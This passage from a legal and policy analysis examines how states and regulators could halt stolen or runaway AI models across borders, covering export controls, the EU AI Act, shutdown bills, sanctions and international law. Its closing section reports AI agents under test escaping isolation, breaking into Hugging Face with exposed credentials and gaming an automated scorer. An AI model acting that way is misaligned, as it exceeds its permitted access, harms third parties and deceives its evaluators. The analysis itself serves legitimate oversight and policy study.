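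There is also a procedural objection, because the section on emerging technologies provides for several agencies to identify a technology together before Commerce controls it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that nobody had carried out an interagency review and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026). His position is harder to defend because the statute ties the interim power to technologies that the agencies have identified together.

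Commerce could avoid some of these problems by putting model weights on its list of controlled items. It did so in January 2025, with a rule that required a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Listing weights would help in Case B, because sending the stolen weights abroad without a licence would be a separate crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years. It would fit the June case less well, since Anthropic wasn't sending its weights to customers. It would not cover openly released models, because the export rules generally exempt published software.

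Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, challenged the directive by suing the government in Washington on 23 June. Its developers include Canadians working in Canada, who would have been cut off even if Anthropic had been able to sort its users. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and wanted the court to set the directive aside. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) adds that Legion asked for a preliminary injunction. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export control statute, the main sanctions statute and the Administrative Procedure Act, which is the usual basis for challenging a federal agency.

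Legion faced a serious obstacle because Congress exempted most export control decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington accepted that a company can still sue if Commerce clearly oversteps its authority, but it ruled against the Chinese textile maker that had sued. Legion might have met even this test, because treating chatbot access as an export is so novel. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export law unprecedented.

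Commerce lifted the controls one week after Legion sued, so the company no longer needed most of what it had asked the court for. Judges normally dismiss a challenge to an order that is no longer in effect, unless the plaintiff shows that the government is likely to do the same thing to it again. The courts might therefore not settle whether the June directive was legal until the government issues a similar one.

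### How far the June case extends

The June case shows that a developer's home government can stop a model abroad within hours, without asking any foreign government, if the developer runs the service and obeys the order. This covers one version of Case A. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. The UK's AI Security Institute was still testing the models when it lost access.

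Anthropic had strong reasons to comply. It is an American company, and breaking export control law is a crime. It also depended on the government's goodwill for future releases. OpenAI had the same incentive. Perez recounts that OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, under protest, although no order required it to.

The directive achieved only one of the possible aims, stopping foreigners from using the models. It didn't require Anthropic to stop running them or to delete any copies, and American employees could lawfully have kept using them. Such a letter also couldn't affect a thief who already had the weights. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical bottleneck, such as a shipment that officials can track.

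A foreign host needs chips, and American export rules continue to cover many advanced chips after their sale abroad. If a host refuses to remove a stolen model, the Commerce Department can put the host on its Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may send it. The host would then struggle to buy new American chips or get spare parts for its old ones. That could worry a growing cloud company a great deal, but its existing chips would keep working, so the model could run for months or years.

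### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The European Union has an explicit power of a kind the United States had to improvise. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The request is effectively an order, because a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

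The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026. Providers' duties began in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market by then into compliance. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The proposal did not target the Article 93 power, but the current starting date of any high-risk rule is worth checking.

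The AI Act applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider outside the EU must generally appoint a representative there, although a provider of openly licensed models needs one only if the model poses systemic risk. The representative gives the Commission a contact in the EU but probably cannot shut the model down. Fines under the Act, like punishment for contempt, have little force against a developer with no European business.

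An order under Article 93 would probably be easier to obey than the American directive, because it would cover a market rather than depend on each user's nationality. A developer could block European addresses and billing accounts and keep serving everyone else. But the model would keep running outside the EU and could still affect people inside it.

Article 93 sets no emergency timetable, so a result within hours is not guaranteed. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and it must let the provider respond to its findings before imposing a fine. It could presumably still move quickly if a model were causing deaths.

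In Case B, the Commission would first have to show that the thief is a provider under the Act, meaning someone who develops a model, or has it developed, and then puts it on the market under their own name. A thief who only copied the weights hasn't developed a model, and one who uses it privately to attack hospitals hasn't put it on the market. A thief who retrained it heavily and sold access to Europeans might qualify. Commission guidelines suggest that someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. If the thief did qualify, the Commission would have a legal basis for an order but still wouldn't know where to send it.

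National authorities have separate powers over AI systems, meaning products built on models. If a system presents a risk, an authority can require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does not act, the authority can itself ban or recall the system. Perez notes that a recall can include disabling a system already in use, which makes this power more useful against a running service than the word "recall" suggests.

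The Act also requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but only the people overseeing the system may press it. A business that has reason to think such a system is dangerous must suspend its use and tell the authorities. Companies that signed a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models have promised to withdraw or recall a model whose risks they consider unacceptable. The code lists loss of control among those risks, but each company judges for itself whether its own model's risks are unacceptable.

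### Stop powers in other countries

Such powers are rare. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding requirement to stop something in only seven. The count leaves out measures against a single user, such as closing an account. Most of the seven apply to a service or to a customer's right to use a system, and only three apply to a running system.

| Law | Who acts | Trigger | What stops |
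|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, national authorities, providers and business users | A risk or a breach of the Act | A model's availability, or a system's sale or use |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The running system |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI | The science and technology minister | An investigation that finds a breach | The operator's service |
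| Vietnam, Law on AI | Developers, providers and the responsible agency | A serious incident | The running system or its availability |
| China, generative AI measures of 2023 | The provider, then regulators | Illegal content, then a refusal to correct or serious circumstances | The content, then the service |
| China, human-like AI measures of 2026 | The provider, then regulators | A major security threat or a breach of the measures | The service |
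| California AI Transparency Act | The company that licensed out the system | A customer removes the function that labels AI content | That customer's use |

The older Korean law comes closest to what a hospital under attack would need. An agency head can ask the developer, user or provider of a system to activate an "emergency shutdown", and they must comply unless they have good cause not to. The agency doesn't need to prove theft or a breach of any AI rule. But Perez doubts the power would work in an emergency, because every central agency holds it and no institution coordinates its use. The minister can also only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, not require it.

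Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. It also requires some large foreign companies to appoint an agent in Korea. But the minister can order a company to stop a breach only after investigating it, so the law is poorly suited to an attack in progress.

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility more clearly between companies and the regulator. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The responsible agency can also require a suspension or recall without waiting for the company to fail first. During a transition period of 12 to 18 months, a risk of serious harm is enough for the agency to act against systems that were running before the law took effect.

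China's rules mainly control information. The 2023 measures require a company to stop generating and transmitting illegal content as soon as it discovers any, and regulators can suspend the whole service if the company refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious. The 2026 measures, which cover chatbots that imitate human companions, also require a company to limit or stop the service after discovering a major security threat and to keep the records. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan even if people are harmed, but a Chinese company would worry more about losing permission to operate. If a foreign service breaks the 2023 rules, the internet regulator can have it blocked in China, but the model keeps running abroad.

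Perez points out that none of the seven laws covers the servers, chips or power supply that an AI agent runs on. This is a serious gap in cross-border cases, where the host may be the only party a government can reach. The government would then have to rely on the rules for hosts or on its general police powers.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

American officials may soon have a clearer legal basis for shutdown orders if Congress takes up the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9917. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, order a company to stop a running model. It would apply only to "covered entities", which must meet three conditions:

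1. The company operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, or a product that incorporates one.
2. It makes the system available to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
3. Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The Secretary would update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year. The bill exempts anyone who operates or offers a system only for personal, academic or other non-commercial use.

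A covered company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. The Secretary would have to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, as well as milder steps such as slowing the system or moving its work to an older version.

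Covered incidents include unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. An incident can also qualify without causing harm if the system interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction or hides a capability or an action from a monitoring tool. The same is true of a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by gaining access to its own weights without permission.

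The bill excludes events during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and other structured testing. This exclusion might be disputed in a case like the Hugging Face intrusion, which began when OpenAI was testing its agents. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applies, and the government could answer that the test stopped being structured when the agents broke into another company's computers. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports the government because it requires a controlled environment, but "other structured testing" has no such definition. Congress should exclude only events that stay inside the test.

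After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary can determine that a covered incident has happened and order any proportionate action without a judge's prior approval. The company must then preserve the weights and the system's operating records, notify its users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. The government must verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or another forensic method. According to Perez, no other American proposal requires a company to preserve the weights. Preservation helps investigators, but it also means the order never deletes the dangerous weights.

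The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to keep obeying the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. This path is short and fairly clear, and Anthropic did not have it in June. However, a company wrongly shut down for several days could still lose a lot of business.

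Ignoring a shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. The government would have to give notice and offer a hearing before imposing either penalty, so the fine would arrive after the emergency. A company with exactly $500 million in revenue from its system could lose all of it in 25 days:

$500 million ÷ $20 million per day = 25 days.

For a company that earns $50 billion, the same 25 days would cost 1% of revenue. The government could also sue for an injunction, which would matter more to a very large company.

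The bill would not apply to the thief in Case B. A thief who runs the model privately does not offer it to anyone, and one who sells access is very unlikely to earn $500 million from it. The Secretary could lower the revenue threshold by rule, but a thief using a false name could ignore an order as easily as an injunction. The Secretary could also order the developer to shut down its own service, but the stolen copy would keep running.

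An ordinary foreign host would not be covered either, because it rents out machines and doesn't operate the model. A large foreign developer could meet the definition, since the bill isn't limited to American companies. The force of an order would then depend on how much business the company has in America, as with any injunction. The bill lets officials investigate abroad only where this is "consistent with applicable law", so it doesn't authorise them to enter a foreign data centre. An order would be even less effective in Case C. A model copying itself to new servers would clearly count as a loss-of-control scenario, but the company receiving the order would no longer control the copies.

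Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with one cosponsor, Nathaniel Moran. According to Perez, the bill was before a House subcommittee on cybersecurity in early October. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Sanctions

Sanctions cut the target off from the money and services of the country that imposes them, in the hope that the target, or somebody it depends on, will change course. They don't order anyone to shut down a model. In the United States, the Treasury Department can freeze a foreign person's American assets and forbid Americans to do business with that person. It usually acts without warning or a court order. A developer can't impose sanctions itself, so it has to persuade officials to use them.

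The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a US sanctions law that took effect in January 2023, closely fits the theft of model weights. It covers foreigners who knowingly took part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of Americans' trade secrets. The theft must also pose a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability. The theft of a frontier model would probably meet this test, but the theft of a small company's chatbot might not. The law requires an asset freeze and a visa ban for individuals, and at least five sanctions from a list for companies.

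The US government first used the law in February 2026, more than three years after it was enacted. It sanctioned Operation Zero, a Russian company that buys and sells ways of breaking into software, along with its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, and a related company in the United Arab Emirates. Peter Williams, a manager at an American defence contractor, had stolen at least eight hacking tools from his employer and sold them to Operation Zero for cryptocurrency. He pleaded guilty in October 2025.

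This case is a close precedent for stolen weights, because Williams also took valuable files that anyone can copy, but it isn't encouraging. The sanctions made business harder for Operation Zero, but they couldn't delete the tools or show who else had them. They also came months after Williams pleaded guilty, when any buyer would already have had the files for a long time.

Sanctions can work much faster on a company that needs American services. Chavez gives the example of MBaer, a Swiss bank that the US Treasury proposed cutting off from the American financial system in February 2026. The next day MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation, although the American measure never became final. A foreign cloud company whose customers pay in dollars might respond just as quickly if threatened with sanctions over a stolen model on its machines.

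Sanctions can also cause a shutdown directly if the host is American and knows who the customer is. After the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, he reportedly lost his Microsoft email. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him, then corrected this after reports that Microsoft had warned the court it would lose service unless it cut him off. If Khan had been renting a server from an American cloud company, the company would also have had to decide whether to cut him off. But a thief using a false name won't match any name on the sanctions list, so the host has no reason to close the account.

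Hosts can change their names too. In July 2025 the United States sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian bulletproof host. By November it had also sanctioned Hypercore, a British company it said Aeza was using as a front to move its internet addresses. A host holding a stolen model could do the same, though expensive GPUs would be harder to move than addresses.

Like contempt, sanctions are a weak threat against someone with nothing to lose in the country that imposes them. A foreign intelligence service that stole the model could operate under them for years. In Case C there may be no person to put on the sanctions list, only hosts that don't know or don't care what they are running. If the hosts' governments protect them, the only option left is to put pressure on those governments.

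## What one state may demand of another, or do itself

International law lets a government argue that the state hosting the servers already owes it help, and sometimes lets it act alone if no help comes. Only states can make these arguments, so a developer that has lost its weights, or a hospital under attack, has to persuade its own government to take up the case.

### Due diligence

The host state's main duty comes from the *Corfu Channel* case. In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but in 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible. The Court found that Albania had watched the strait so closely that it must have known about the mines, and that it had not warned the ships. Under this duty, which lawyers call due diligence, a state must not "allow knowingly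 its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

The rule suits AI models because the victim doesn't have to identify the operator. But the Court refused to assume that Albania knew about the mines merely because they were in its waters. A government probably doesn't know about one rented server among thousands until somebody tells it. The victim's most important step is therefore to send a detailed warning with the server's address and logs of the attack.

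*Trail Smelter* shows how serious the harm must be. Fumes from a smelter in British Columbia had damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1941 arbitrators held that a state may not let its territory be used to cause such damage if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. They also set rules for running the smelter in future. A model that breaks into hospitals would surely cause serious harm, but a stolen model that only answers customers' questions mostly costs its developer money, which may not be serious enough.

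CCDCOE's *Scenario 06*, from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, applies the duty to cyberattacks. A host state breaks it only if all of these are true:

1. The operation violated another state's rights.
2. It came from or through the host state's territory.
3. It would have been unlawful if the host state had done it itself.
4. It had serious adverse consequences for the victim state.
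5. The host state knew about it, or should have known.
6. The host state did not take all feasible measures to stop it.

In CCDCOE's fictional example, a cyberattack causes a fatal air crash, and the state it came from replies that its laws don't let it touch private servers. CCDCOE rejects this excuse. Few countries have a law that lets officials halt a running model, but a government that has received a proper warning can't use the lack of one as a defence.

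The duty is one of effort, so a state has met it even if its police raid the right data centre an hour after the thief has moved the model. A poor state with few cybercrime officers owes less than a rich one. In the centre's view, a state also need not prevent every attack, which would mean inspecting everyone's servers. Luo (2026) suggests that states could carry out the duty through proportionate rules for cloud companies. The companies themselves would still have no duty under international law.

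Due diligence is most useful in Case B, once the stolen model starts attacking people. It is of little use in Case A if the complaint is that a lawful model is too dangerous, because the host state would usually break no rule by running such a model itself. In Case C, the victim has to warn every state where a copy runs, and each state is responsible only for its own failure to act.

### Whether the duty binds anyone

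States disagree about whether due diligence is legally binding in cyberspace. CCDCOE lists twelve states that say it is, including Australia, France, Germany and Japan. Israel, Britain, Canada and New Zealand have described it as a voluntary norm or an unsettled question. They can cite a 2015 report in which a UN group of government experts said only that states "should" not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful cyber acts. Most governments haven't taken a position on how international law applies to cyber operations. The Council of Europe counts 35 states and two international organisations that have.

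The supporters seem to have the better argument, because nothing in *Corfu Channel* limits the duty to mines or the sea. The sceptics reply that customary law depends on what states do and accept as law, and that states would be unlikely to have agreed on a voluntary norm if they thought they were already bound.

Even a state that wins this argument may struggle to enforce the duty. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. It can issue urgent orders, and in March 2022 it issued one against Russia 18 days after Ukraine applied, but Russia ignored it. Albania settled Britain's claim over the destroyers only in the 1990s.

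### When the conduct is the state's own

The claim is much stronger if the attack itself counts as an act of the state, a question lawyers call attribution. The usual guide is the *Articles on State Responsibility*, which a UN legal body adopted in 2001. Anything a state's army, police or intelligence service does in its official role counts as the state's act, even if the officers exceed their instructions. According to CCDCOE's *National position of Japan (2021)*, the conduct of private people counts only if they act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

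This is a demanding test. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had armed, trained and financed the contra rebels, but did not attribute all of the rebels' abuses to it. The thief's attacks in Case B are therefore not attributable to a government that merely tolerates the thief, though that government may have failed in due diligence.

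The attribution rules have no category for a model that acts by itself. An army's deployment of a model is an act of the state, but there may be no state act if a private company loses control of one. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* raises the question of state responsibility for the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI is a private company and nothing public suggests that the US government directed the agents, so the intrusion was probably not an act of the United States. A state can also become responsible later by adopting what others did, as Iran did in 1979 when it endorsed the students' seizure of the American embassy. A government that found a model running by itself and decided to protect and use it might become responsible for the model's earlier acts in the same way.

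If a foreign state owns the servers, a claimant who sues in their own country's courts will usually fail. *Guarding the Gates and Shaping the Battlefield* (Franchini, 2024) explains that state immunity shields a state from foreign courts. A court also can't normally seize property that a foreign government uses for official purposes, even if the property is in the court's own country. Commercial activity has less protection, so a state-owned cloud company that rents GPUs to the public is easier to sue than an intelligence agency.

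Cyberattacks by foreign governments have produced conflicting rulings. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), an American appeal court dismissed a Maryland man's claim that Ethiopia had put spyware on his computer, on the ground that part of the wrong took place abroad. In 2022 the English High Court let a Saudi dissident in London pursue a similar claim against Saudi Arabia, but he relied on an exception to immunity for personal injury. A foreign state that steals a developer's weights causes no such injury. The developer's government can still bring a claim against that state, because immunity applies only in national courts.

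### Is a remote shutdown a violation of sovereignty?

If the host state refuses to act, the victim state's cyber agency may be able to break into the server and disable the model. The closest precedent, again *Corfu Channel*, suggests that doing so could violate the host state's sovereignty. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the strait for mines without Albania's consent, partly to secure them as evidence. The Court rejected Britain's argument that this was permissible self-help and declared that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty.

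Governments disagree about whether the same applies when nobody physically crosses the border. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes their positions. France and the African Union, which represents 55 states, hold that any unauthorised access to computers in another state violates its sovereignty. Most Western governments that have taken a position, and Japan, count access as a violation only if it has some effect, such as physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with government functions. Britain doesn't accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. The United States says only that an operation may break international law "in certain circumstances".

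For France, the violation occurs as soon as the agency logs in. Under the effects test, looking around the server might be lawful, but disabling the model probably counts as loss of functionality. A government could argue that the server still works and has lost only one program. Britain would ask instead whether the operation coerced the host state in matters that state is entitled to decide for itself, and switching off a criminal's server doesn't obviously do that.

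Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the strict French and African position, and that AI gives powerful states a reason to accept it. Copying weights leaves the original model working, so under the effects test a foreign intelligence service that steals them may not have violated sovereignty. A government that wants to call such theft unlawful needs the strict rule. But that rule would also make the government's own remote shutdowns unlawful unless it had a special justification.

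The strict rule's weakness is that the states with the most capable hackers keep breaking into foreign networks. Kurosaki answers that a state doesn't weaken a rule by breaking it and denying the breach. That is right in principle, but secrecy also makes it hard to know what states accept as law. Yamaguchi, in *越境サイバー行動により生じる主権侵害の評価基準*, suggests judging particular types of operation instead of choosing one threshold for all. This seems sensible for AI, since freezing a stolen model and spying on a ministry have little in common.

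### Japan's new powers

Japan has created a legal framework for such operations. Since 1 October 2026, its police and armed forces may enter an attacker's server and neutralise it before damage occurs, as reported in TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026). An independent body normally reviews each operation in advance, and officials must also consult beforehand if the server is abroad, according to the Ministry of Defense's *アクセス・無害化措置で自衛隊はなにをするの？* (2025). These powers could plausibly cover a model attacking Japanese hospitals, but not one that has merely been stolen.

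The Japanese law, like an American warrant for a remote search, gives permission only under domestic law. *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価* (Yamaguchi, 2025), a paper from Japan's defence research institute, accepts that some states could see an operation abroad as a violation of sovereignty. It says the scheme doesn't rest on self-defence, but countermeasures or necessity might justify an operation. It recommends testing each measure beforehand, so that its effects don't spread, and publishing some information afterwards.

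### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes against another state that has already wronged it, to make that state comply with its obligations. It must be proportionate, temporary and, as far as possible, reversible, and it may not involve force. The injured state should normally demand compliance and give notice first, although several governments say they can skip the notice if it would defeat the purpose. Notice would often defeat the purpose here, because a model file can be transferred elsewhere in 13 minutes.

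A countermeasure has to respond to a wrong by a state, so the thief's conduct alone doesn't justify one. The victim has to show that the host state broke a duty of its own, most likely due diligence. If Britain is right that due diligence isn't binding, a host state that ignores a warning may have done nothing that justifies a countermeasure. Britain may not need one, because it also doubts that the shutdown would violate sovereignty. A government that accepts the strict view of sovereignty but rejects due diligence would find the shutdown hardest to justify.

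Another objection is that a countermeasure is supposed to press the host state to act, whereas disabling the model does what the host state should have done. A government could reply that Japan and others don't require a countermeasure to be the same kind of act as the breach, and that a shutdown is milder than most alternatives. CCDCOE discusses one such alternative, flooding hundreds of government servers with traffic, which could cut off e-prescriptions and tax returns for people who had nothing to do with the attack. Disabling one rented server is easier to defend as proportionate.

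The agency could make the step reversible by encrypting the weights and keeping the key instead of deleting the file. It should also be sure of its facts, because a state that acts on a mistaken belief is responsible for a wrong. A small country may lack the skills to do any of this. Estonia believes that other states may take countermeasures on a victim state's behalf, but France rejects this and Canada sees too little state practice to support it.

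### Necessity

A plea of necessity doesn't require the host state to have done anything wrong, so it fits Case C best. Under Article 25 of the *Articles on State Responsibility*, the state's act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. A state can't rely on necessity if it contributed to the situation.

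*The plea of necessity* (Arimatsu and Schmitt, 2021) calls necessity an "oft overlooked" response to hostile cyber operations. In 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, leaking oil. After salvage failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the oil, and no state protested. That example is encouraging, but the ship wasn't on another state's territory, and everyone could see the spill. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea that environmental danger justified abandoning a joint dam project, because the danger was uncertain and Hungary had other ways to deal with it.

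A model that is shutting down hospital equipment now might satisfy the test if the host state doesn't respond, but one that might become dangerous next year wouldn't. The requirement that the act be the only way is also harder to meet when there are many copies. If disabling one server leaves twenty others attacking the same hospital, the host state can argue that the operation protected nothing, so the victim state would do better to plan action against all known copies together. If the model escaped from the victim state's own military laboratory, that state probably contributed to the danger, which would bar it from using the plea.

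### Self-defence and the "unwilling or unable" doctrine

A state may use force in another state's territory with that state's consent, with the authority of the UN Security Council, or in self-defence against an armed attack. A government would need one of these grounds to bomb the data centre hosting a model, but would rarely need one to disable the model remotely, because doing so would rarely amount to force.

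A model's actions might count as an armed attack if they killed people or caused serious destruction, but stealing weights or data would not. It is unclear whether the attacker has to be a state. The UN Charter doesn't require this, but in a 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the West Bank, the International Court of Justice described self-defence as a response to an attack by a state.

The United States and others argue that a victim state may use force against a private group if the state the group operates from is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, traces the idea partly to the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States to attack rebels and their supporters. Britain later argued that its protests to the Americans had achieved nothing. A survey cited by Terranova found that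 ten states, mostly Western, explicitly endorsed the doctrine. Syria, Cuba, Venezuela and Ecuador objected to its use in Syria. Russia, one of the ten, invoked the doctrine over Georgia in 2002 but condemned American reliance on it in 2014.

Objectors point out that the victim decides for itself whether the other state is unwilling or unable. Terranova thinks AI makes this worse, because the poorest countries will often be unable to stop an AI-enabled attack from their territory. He would therefore drop "unable" from the test. That would protect a state that is doing its best, but it could leave the victim with no lawful response to a continuing attack. Consent solves most of this problem, because a state that can't find the server can invite foreign experts to help. If it refuses serious help while people are dying, it starts to look unwilling. In Case C, with copies in several states, the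 victim would have to justify force separately in each one.

### When a state's AI uses force by mistake

Suppose a government sends its own AI agent to disable a stolen model, and the agent spreads and shuts down a hospital in a third country. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, Buchan (2026) would hold the state responsible for an unlawful use of force without proof of intention or negligence. Buchan notes that most writers would disagree, because they think the ban in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter requires intention.

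Buchan relies partly on the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, in which the pilots used an outdated map. China called the attack a breach of international law "[w]hether deliberate or not". More recently, Australia and New Zealand have said that the "intended or reasonably expected" effects of a cyber operation count. The Belgrade evidence is weak because, as Buchan admits, no state specifically cited the ban on force. The recent statements are better evidence, but only a few governments have addressed the point so directly.

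Buchan requires causation rather than intention. The harm must be one that would not have happened without the state's conduct, and that a reasonable state in the same position could have foreseen. A state is responsible if its surveillance drone crashes in a forecast storm, but not if it crashes in a freak storm. A hacker's interference relieves the state of responsibility only if it was unforeseeable. If a state deploys an AI system without adequate testing, Buchan would treat almost everything the system does as foreseeable.

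The standard is demanding, and it gives governments a good reason to test a shutdown tool before using it. But it doesn't treat every error as a use of force. Buchan would require serious effects, which can include deleted data or disabled networks as well as physical damage. Wiping one stolen copy of a model from a rented machine would almost certainly not be serious enough.

Buchan also considered software that a state sends to copy data but that decides by itself to delete data or shut down networks, and believed that technology had not reached that stage. The Hugging Face intrusion, which nobody had planned, came close to it. After that intrusion, a government would find it hard to claim that such behaviour was unforeseeable.

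### Sabotage as deterrence

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that great powers would threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that endangered their survival. They proposed building a stable system of deterrence on this threat, analogous to nuclear deterrence, and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The sabotage could range from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

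Whether MAIM would work as a strategy is a separate question from whether it is lawful. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares it with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for a treaty whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Such plans depend on noticing a dangerous project and interrupting it in time, so they suit a large training site much better than a finished model, which may already be on servers in several countries.

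The legal case for sabotaging a rival's project is weak. A state that trains a powerful model on its own territory has usually broken no duty to its rivals, so they have no grounds for countermeasures. It hasn't attacked anyone, so a rival could claim self-defence only if an armed attack were at least imminent. Necessity is the most plausible argument, but the imminent peril it requires is hard to prove because experts disagree about how dangerous such a project would be and when.

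The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* notes that most cyber sabotage would probably not amount to a use of force, but that other rules, such as sovereignty, would still restrict it. A physical attack, such as bombing a data centre, would be a use of force. The UN Charter forbids threatening force as well as using it, and the International Court of Justice said in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. A government could therefore break the law just by openly threatening to bomb a rival's data centre.

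## How fast existing law could act in three cases

A court, regulator or foreign government cannot act against a model until someone detects it and finds out where it is running. Stopping it takes up to seven steps: detecting it, attributing it to someone, locating the host, getting an order, serving the order, halting inference and checking for copies. Some of these can happen at the same time. No publicly known case of a stolen or runaway model has gone through all seven, so the times below are estimates, each based on the closest real event.

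### Detection and attribution in July 2026

The best evidence on detection and attribution comes from the intrusion at Hugging Face. In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems, with some safeguards switched off and the agents supposedly isolated from the internet. OpenAI's technical report says the agents began reaching the public internet on 8 July. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them pass the test, and got in partly by using login details its users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they took over part of the company's production systems.

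Nobody had told the agents to cheat on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. The inquiry found that the agents developed a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the automated scorer accept it.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and that staff closed the security hole, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. When staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, and worked through more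 than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the attack ended two days after Hugging Face detected it.

Identifying the attacker took longer. Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July without knowing which model had attacked it, and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents had used for storage, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. The companies made the connection four days after the public notice, nine days after the break-in began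 and twelve days after the agents first reached the internet.

That is probably close to the best a victim with no suspect can expect. Both companies are American, both wanted the answer, and each held part of the evidence. The trail was misleading because an agent had run part of the attack through an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the public. An investigator following the traffic with a court order might have reached Modal first, and then the customer, who was not the attacker.

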